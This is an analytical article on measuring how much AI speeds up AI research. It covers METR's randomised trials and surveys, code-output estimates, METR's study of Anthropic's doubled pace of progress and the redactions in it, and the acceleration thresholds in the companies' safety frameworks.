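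A single impressive model can also cause a false alarm. Todd considers several explanations for the apparent jump with Claude Mythos Preview. It may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. The company may have made an unusually large, one-time increase in training compute, which would fit with a price about five times as high. AI may also have learned general skills that carry over to longer tasks, or it may have sped up Anthropic's research. Todd finds the fluke and the compute increase most plausible. The next few models should help distinguish a lasting change from a one-time jump.

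Finally, public series date each model by its release, and the time between finishing a model and releasing it can change. If the true pace is 15 points a year and companies cut this delay from three months to one over a year, the public sees 14 months of progress in that year, or 17.5 points, though research is no faster. A longer delay can hide a real speedup. If the true pace rose to 20 points a year while the delay grew by three months, the public index would still gain only 15 points that year. Anthropic's internal index, which includes unreleased models, shows a pace that has roughly doubled.

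## Measuring what AI adds to AI research

Public records show how fast AI is improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from AI itself. To find out, researchers need to measure four things inside AI companies: what share of the work AI does, how much more productive it makes each researcher, how much research the whole company produces, and how fast its models improve. People often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

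### Why one can rise without the next

AI can do a larger share of the work without speeding it up. If Claude writes a program in ten minutes and an engineer spends the next three hours finding its mistakes, AI has written all the code, but the engineer might have finished just as quickly without it.

Uplift can rise without a company producing much more research, because other steps can still delay projects. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once staff were producing more code. Its employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

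More research doesn't guarantee faster progress either, because each new improvement may be worth less than earlier ones.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much can get lost between a task and a whole job. Suppose a project takes 16 hours, half of it coding, and AI makes the coding 8 times faster. The coding now takes one hour and the other work still takes eight, so the project takes nine hours and goes 1.8 times as fast. In general,

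speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*),

where *s* is the share of time that coding used to take and *k* is how many times faster it has become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Making the coding 80 times faster instead of 8 would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to just under 2.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of whatever AI has made easier. This is a large part of why the measures below disagree.

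### Experiments

The most direct way to measure what AI adds is a randomised trial. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

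That result is out of date because the tools have changed so much, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how fast they work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut time per task by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by 4 per cent for the new recruits. The confidence intervals for both estimates include zero.

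METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks they are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

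Suppose AI shortens half of a developer's tasks by 10 per cent and the other half, which used to take equally long, by 90 per cent. If the developer keeps the second half out of the trial, the trial finds a saving of 10 per cent instead of 50. As AI gets better, more tasks move into the second group, so repeated trials could show a flat trend even as the true uplift grew.

Timing tasks has also become harder, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks.

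Another approach is to estimate time savings from records of people working with AI. In an exploratory analysis of this kind, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff cut the time their tasks took by a factor of between 1.5 and 13 when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These figures cover only the tasks that people chose to give to the agent, so METR treats them as a soft upper bound on uplift.

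### Surveys

Surveys can cover a person's whole job, but they rely on people guessing what they would have achieved without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked, in three different wordings, how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

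The two can differ because people take on jobs they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours, which makes the person 3.9 times as fast even if AI was no help in the other 36 hours. But few people would have spent 120 hours on that website, so it is probably worth much less than 120 hours of ordinary work.

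Something similar happens inside AI companies. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes greatly reduced one class of errors, but Anthropic says they wouldn't have been made without Claude, so counting them as four years of saved labour would exaggerate what AI added.

METR therefore considers value a better guide than speed to AI's effect on research, though people may overstate value too. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed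 responded.

Anthropic reports surveys of its own staff in system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 people. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company polled 130 people, and their median answer was the fourfold gain mentioned earlier.

Anthropic tried to exclude extra tasks from its fourfold figure by asking only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still count the extra tasks, and Anthropic expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower. The fourfold figure may be higher than METR's partly because Anthropic's staff use AI more effectively, and partly because Anthropic's question was closer to METR's question about speed, which had a median answer of threefold.

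### Counting code

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x.

He argues from how researchers choose to spend their time when code becomes quick to write. Suppose research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of researchers' time. Even if coding became instant, they could only double the other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. If they actually produce eight times as much, and they use their time sensibly, the extra code must be worth something to them.

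In Kwa's simplest model, research output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. If researchers keep spending half their time on coding and produce eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The earlier example gave only 1.8 because the researcher kept the same mix of work, whereas researchers here get some benefit from having far more code.

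Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other work. This hardly changed the uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

When coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, people move their time away from coding. To still produce eight times as much code, they must have become extremely fast at it, which leaves them plenty of time for everything else. When the two are easy to substitute, a smaller speed-up in coding is enough, but each extra line is worth more. These effects almost cancel for an eightfold rise, but that is a mathematical coincidence, and they wouldn't cancel so neatly for a much larger rise.

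The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes are costly. It falls further if AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. A rough middle value of 1.83 would make Anthropic's real increase 4.4-fold and lower Kwa's estimate of uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

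Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was writing most of it. It reached 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. For wordiness to explain this, newer models would have to write much wordier code than the ones just before them, and he has heard little to suggest that they do. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and more if AI also helps with other work.

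Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest model would then give an uplift of only about 1.6.

Kwa's inference that the extra code is valuable depends on the assumption that researchers use their time well. Someone who doubts this could instead treat the eightfold rise as a sign that people are writing code because it has become easy or fun. Kwa himself gives examples of barely useful code at METR, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. The line count is compatible with either view, and distinguishing between them would require internal data on what the new code is for.

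Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45, to convert uplift into a speed-up for a whole company's research. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research about 1.8-fold, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.5.

This fits Anthropic's assessment in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. In August the company still didn't believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The staff poll fits less well, because by Greenblatt's formula a fourfold uplift would have made research 2.1 times as fast. Either the staff were too optimistic or labour matters less than the formula assumes.

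### What companies hand over to AI

Measures of delegation show how much of the work people have stopped doing themselves. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February 2026. Chan and colleagues cite this August figure as the share of work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision.

If that work used to take 26 per cent of staff time and now takes none, research would go 1.35 times as fast, everything else being equal. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. It could be smaller, because supervision takes time and the company may have handed over its least important projects first.

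Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code completes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. A Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and staff can change which tasks they give it, so part of the rise may not reflect better work.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim describes the system's abilities rather than the share of research it does.

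The definition allows for a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Tasks lasting several days probably need more help, although that figure includes older agents and may understate what the newest can do alone. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, even now.

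Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and daily use by the median user among its researchers would have cost more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But an agent can spend a whole day on failed attempts, so these figures measure research inputs rather than results.

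The number of experiments per researcher is closer to an output, and it reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its compute has also grown a lot. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's tokens and experiments, described earlier, suggests that a large rise in AI use may produce little extra research. Other benefits don't appear in either count. For example, researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main internal channels, apparently because agents solve the problems, which also saves their colleagues' time.

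Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding inference. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. It might have risen from 0.3 to 30 per cent, or from 0.01 to 1 per cent, and these two cases would have very different implications for the strength of the feedback loop.

### Tests of autonomous research

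Testing AI on research tasks avoids the need to guess what people would have done without it. But the tests have been getting too easy for AI. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning that their scores were so close to the maximum that further improvement would barely show. By early 2026 METR's expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated too.

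Part of the reason is that a good benchmark task has a fixed goal and a cheap, automatic way to score the result. These features also make a task well suited to reinforcement learning, so companies can train their models on similar ones. Harder replacements are slow to make, because someone has to find out how long a skilled person needs for each task. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizon took people eight hours or less.

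A few tests have no maximum score. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. Skill at this kind of task also doesn't carry over to all engineering. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but the models solved few complex debugging problems.

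Judgement is harder to test. As mentioned earlier, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases, but Anthropic picked those 129 cases because the researcher was about to take a detour. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from one model to the next is still informative, but Claude's judgement isn't generally better than a researcher's.

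Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

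Claude agents did much better in Anthropic's April 2026 project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. One likely reason the agents did better is that they had a score to improve. A score is very useful to agents that can try hundreds of variations, because they can tell which ones are better, but much of research consists of working out how to judge the results.

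Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and authors may be harsh judges of work that approaches their question differently. Companies have also released stronger models since. But the result matches the companies' own reports that people still choose the problems and judge the results.

### Which measures can show a trend

A single trial or shadow evaluation measures how much AI contributes at one point in time. To show whether that contribution is growing, researchers have to repeat the measurement with the same questions and comparable people, on a scale high enough to record further gains.

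METR's survey hints at a trend because it asked about three dates. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. That would be a rise of 54 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the second, so respondents expect the gain to keep growing, but at a slower rate. But all three figures come from one survey, and the first relies on memory and the last is a forecast. METR hopes to survey the same people again.

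The share of research work that AI does is easy to track over time but can hide acceleration as it approaches 100 per cent. Suppose AI does its part of the work instantly. Research goes twice as fast when AI's share reaches 50 per cent, four times as fast at 75 per cent and eight times as fast at 87.5 per cent. Each doubling of speed adds less to the share than the one before, so anyone who looked only at the share would think progress in automation was slowing.

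| Measure | Level or trend | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Level | People keep the most AI-friendly tasks out, and do so more as AI improves |
| Worker surveys | Trend, if the same people answer the same questions again | People may misjudge their gains by a different amount each time |
| Merged code per engineer | Trend | The value of a line of code changes as AI writes more of it |
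| Share of work that AI leads | Trend in automation | It has a ceiling and doesn't measure speed |
| Share of compute used for coding inference | Trend in use | OpenAI published the growth without the starting level |
| Benchmarks with a maximum score | Trend until models saturate them | The score stops rising when models reach the maximum |
| Anthropic's code speed-up test | Trend in one narrow skill | The goal and the score are fixed in advance |
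| Shadow evaluations | Level so far | Each needs new unpublished papers and their authors' time |

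## Finding the cause: METR's study of Anthropic

If a company's models begin to improve faster after its researchers start using AI, the cause may be the AI, or it may be the chips the company bought, the people it hired, the data it collected or the new methods it found over the same months. To show that AI research is compounding, a study has to establish that the pace rose, that the use of AI explains the rise and the other changes don't, and that AI's effect grows as the models improve.

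| What analysts must show | Evidence that would support it | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of progress rose | Scores on the same tests for all of a company's models over several years, including unreleased ones | An unusually slow earlier period, or one unusually large model |
| Compute, hiring, data and new methods don't explain the rise | The growth rate of each input before and after the change | A method whose benefits arrive gradually |
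| The use of AI explains it | Trials that withhold AI at random, or comparisons of teams that use it more and less | AI use and the pace rising together for separate reasons |
| AI's effect grows as models improve | Estimates of AI's contribution for several successive models, each running on the same amount of compute | More copies of AI at work, rather than better AI |

An input that keeps growing at its usual rate can't explain a faster pace. Suppose a company's training compute quadruples every year. If each doubling adds 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compute contributes a steady 9 points a year. To gain another 13.5 points a year from compute alone, the company would need three more doublings a year, so its compute would have to grow 32-fold instead of fourfold.

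Companies keep most of this evidence to themselves. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its own.

### What METR saw

METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published it on 5 November. METR doesn't accept payment for such work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies do give METR access to their models and free usage, which METR also uses for its own research.

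*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the information it had access to. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. It also supplied records crediting particular advances to particular people. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on pre-agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones, and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

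The internal scores covered three models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. METR could therefore measure progress up to the month it finished its study, without waiting for Anthropic to release the models.

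### How much the pace rose

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is a judgement by METR's staff, and it allows for doubts that a statistical interval leaves out.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes some private benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

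Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models. METR varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the set of models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version of the analysis still showed roughly a doubling.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates from the same scores that the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one. Like Todd, he thinks a much larger training run gave Claude Mythos Preview a one-time jump in ability, and his estimate allows for that jump.

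A jump of the size he needs is plausible. In Anthropic's own fit, its index rises by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. The index would gain about 26 points in a year at 1.9 times that pace and about 19 at 1.4 times, so the jump has to account for the 7-point difference. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, and Claude Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, only 1 point above it. Seven points would correspond to roughly three times the training compute the trend would predict.

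Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR has said that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That answers Ord only for readers who trust METR, but newer models' scores will also help settle the dispute. If the two paces continue, Ord's line and METR's will be nearly 7 points apart by October 2027. Even Ord's reading shows an acceleration, so the dispute is about its size.

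### Compute, hiring, data and new methods

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This and Ord's point about Mythos Preview seem to conflict but could both be right, because a company whose total compute grows steadily can still train models of uneven size, and a large model after several small ones will look like a leap. METR also had Anthropic's compute records, which Ord lacked.

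Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks none of these can explain why it has lasted. That is reasonable for a burst of hiring or a single batch of data, which would speed up progress only for a while. It is less convincing for a breakthrough, because reasoning models raised the pace for a long time in Epoch AI's data. METR may have good evidence that nothing similar happened at Anthropic in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning.

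METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role at the start. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes the company as saying it interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was least able to prove publicly.

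AI is a better explanation for the pace in the summer of 2026 than for the trend's original steepening around October 2025. Claude had by then become good enough to write code on its own for hours, but a model finished that autumn was the product of research from the months before. Anthropic's output of code per person also rose most steeply later, in the first half of 2026, according to Kwa's figures.

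### What "80 per cent" means

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about that number. This doesn't mean that AI does 80 per cent of the research, or that progress would be 80 per cent slower without it.

One way to divide a speed-up is to treat it as the product of two factors, one for AI and one for everything else. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up on a logarithmic scale, its factor is 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and the factor for everything else is 1.9^0.2, or about 1.14. An 80 per cent share would give quite different factors at the ends of METR's range.

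| Overall speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone | Speed-up from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| 1.9 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.25 |

METR says, more cautiously, that AI probably explains "a majority" of the acceleration. If AI's share were just over half, its factor in the middle row would fall to about 1.4.

The published evidence for AI's share comes mostly from Anthropic's employees. One researcher told METR that they were finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw some signs that AI working alone will soon play a larger role. Rodriguez reports that researchers see early signs of this in several parts of the training process.

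In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

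By a rough calculation, a 12-fold uplift is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of that size with no extra compute for experiments would make research about 3.9 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data. If AI sped up only the algorithmic part, overall progress would be 2.8 to 3.3 times as fast. For AI to make overall progress 1.67 times as fast, the uplift would need to be only three- to fourfold, which is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in April.

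Delay could explain part of the difference, because staff were rating a model that Anthropic had only recently trained, and whatever it helps them discover will show up in later models. The formula could also be wrong. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates an even less favourable conversion, with a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering yielding only 1.15 to 1.2 times the overall progress.

### The redactions

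METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR remained free to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say which findings depended on it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's text, includes METR's view that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

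Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers that worry METR. He said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which match his, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

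His argument is strong for anything that identifies a technique but weaker for summary numbers, because a rival can't copy anything from learning that AI accounts for 80 per cent of a speed-up, or from learning the calculation's margin of error. But METR says some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they conceal, so outsiders can't tell how much more Anthropic could safely have published.

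Readers might also suspect that a company about to sell shares would like to appear to be moving fast. The record points the other way. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below twofold, and METR, which also read a private version, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's own calculation from the private figures came to 1.97. (Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the threshold it had set for such an acceleration.)

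METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. After seeing the evidence, most of those on the project came to believe in a doubling, though they still disagree among themselves. Their conclusion is more persuasive because it went against their expectations. But they may still have misread the evidence, much of which METR says allowed several plausible interpretations.

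### Easily checked tasks

The AECI mostly measures tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high.

Evidence from OpenAI supports the worry, because the gap between its models' performance on coding tests and on its real research tasks has kept widening. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's time horizon predict. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released anything as detailed, so his finding doesn't show that Anthropic's real work failed to speed up.

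Benchmarks can also miss real progress, because they measure only the abilities their questions require. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't risen much faster, even though AI has begun to help settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

If only easily checked abilities have accelerated, the next generation of models will speed up one part of AI research and leave the rest to people. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball raises the related question of who specifies the "well-specified" tasks, and suspects that it is very often human researchers, working towards goals set by managers.

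### A slow baseline and a late start

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make its later speed-up look larger. It also acknowledges that the speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with Anthropic's own past. Anthropic might have been catching up, which is easier than leading because rivals have already shown what is possible. Or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

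Some evidence supports the catching-up story. In Epoch AI's data, versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record for models without reasoning in June and October 2024, early in METR's baseline period. Anthropic's models then fell behind OpenAI's as reasoning models took over. When Ramez Naam placed Mythos Preview on the public index, it broke the trend for Anthropic's models but only moved Claude from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether that comparison means much. thezvi thinks each Claude should be compared with the one before it, since whatever made earlier models underperform on the index should affect later ones too.

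But a slow baseline probably explains only a little of the result. If points on the two indexes are worth about the same, and the normal pace is the industry's 15 points a year rather than Anthropic's 13.6, a gain of 26 points in a year is still about 1.7 times normal. Catching up also can't easily explain Anthropic's progress after it took the lead, and Rodriguez describes the three unreleased models as better than any the public has seen. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist whose model of automation appeared earlier, checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

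Another limit is that METR studied only one company, which had invited it in. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets much less of a speed-up because its models are worse at coding and research, although its staff may be using Anthropic's. Anthropic may therefore be getting a larger speed-up than the rest of the industry. Its pace may also depend partly on ideas from its rivals, so the same methods might not have doubled the pace of a company working in isolation.

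### Why the public index shows no doubling

The record on the public ECI rose at almost the same rate before and after August 2025, at just under 15 points a year. Anthropic's pace could still have doubled, because the record tracks the best model from any company. If Anthropic's best model were 6 points behind a record rising 15 points a year, and Anthropic doubled its pace from 14 points a year to 28, it would take about five and a half months to catch up. The doubling would not affect the record until then.

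Once Anthropic is in front, the public record should steepen, but only if Anthropic releases its models, since the record leaves out any it keeps internal. Epoch AI's September data also ended before most of the new models existed. thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. That argument is much harder to maintain when the internal models are included.

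The two indexes also contain different benchmarks, so they could diverge even if they covered the same models. For example, Anthropic's models might have improved most at the kinds of work its private tests measure.

If the doubling is real and lasting, public records should start to exceed Epoch AI's predicted range as Anthropic releases its new-generation models or rivals reach the same pace, closing the gap between the series. If the records stay within that range through most of 2027, either the companies are holding back their best models for longer or the internal index has overstated the change.

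### From a doubled pace to loop strength

Better AI contributes to research in two ways, which METR's 80 per cent figure combines. Each AI researcher becomes more capable, and the company runs more of them. Only the increase in capability is feedback in the strict sense, because the company has to buy more inference compute to run more copies.

This is Ball's objection from earlier, and he reports similar doubts from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. One doubt is that compute spending has been growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. Anthropic has had the money to spend. Todd estimates that its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. METR saw figures for spending on AI agents, but there is no public breakdown of how much of AI's contribution came from better models and how much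 from more chips.

Extra inference compute could account for much of AI's speed-up of research. Suppose the amount of useful work that AI does for Anthropic has grown 20-fold, fivefold from extra inference compute and fourfold from better models. If a given proportional increase in that work speeds up research equally whichever source it comes from, AI's 1.67-fold speed-up is the product of about 1.32 from the extra compute and 1.27 from the better models.

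Even if all of the 1.67 came from feedback, that wouldn't show that the loop strength is above 1. By the formula 1/(1 − *r*), a strength of only 0.4 would produce it, or nearly 0.6 if the loop works only on software and software is half of overall progress. At either strength, progress would slow down if Anthropic stopped adding chips and people.

The numbers also don't show that the strength is below 1, because the formula applies to a pace that has settled, and Anthropic's may still be rising. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would block further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic also redacted the analysis. Even if no bottleneck blocks progress for a year, that wouldn't show how much each improvement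 adds to the next.

The least certain part of the causal case is therefore whether AI's effect is growing with each generation of models. METR believes that AI's contribution has increased over time, and in the polls, staff gave higher answers for newer models. The share of research that Claude leads has also risen steeply. But the polls are unreliable, and AI can lead more of the research without speeding it up overall.

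One year of scores can't settle it either. If Anthropic's pace jumped to 1.9 times its old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, its index would have gained about 13 points by April 2026 and 26 by October. If the pace instead rose steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate over the year, the index would have gained about 10 points by April and the same 26 by October. The 3-point difference in April is too small to detect from a handful of models. Yet by October 2026, Anthropic would be improving its models almost one and a half times as fast in the second case as in the first.

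## Thresholds AI companies have set in advance

Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI roughly doubles the pace of its progress, so the argument over whether the pace has doubled has practical consequences. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar promises. Each company describes a worrying development in advance and says how it will respond.

### Where the companies draw the line

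*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can reach the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as "two years at baseline" would have. Anthropic notes that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

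Three conditions narrow the definition. The new pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automated research or engineering must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a full year of results, because the threshold also applies if it expects such a doubling.

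The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to that level. A model reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a generation's worth of model progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months running.

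The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for automation and acceleration. AI reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. It reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google DeepMind listed both levels as not reached when it released Gemini 4 Argon, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30 per cent.

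Companies often revise these documents, so the table gives the date of each version. It compares the tests of pace and leaves out the tests of what a single model can do.

| | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, acceleration level (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Progress in capabilities across its models | Time needed for a new generation of models | Pace of AI progress |
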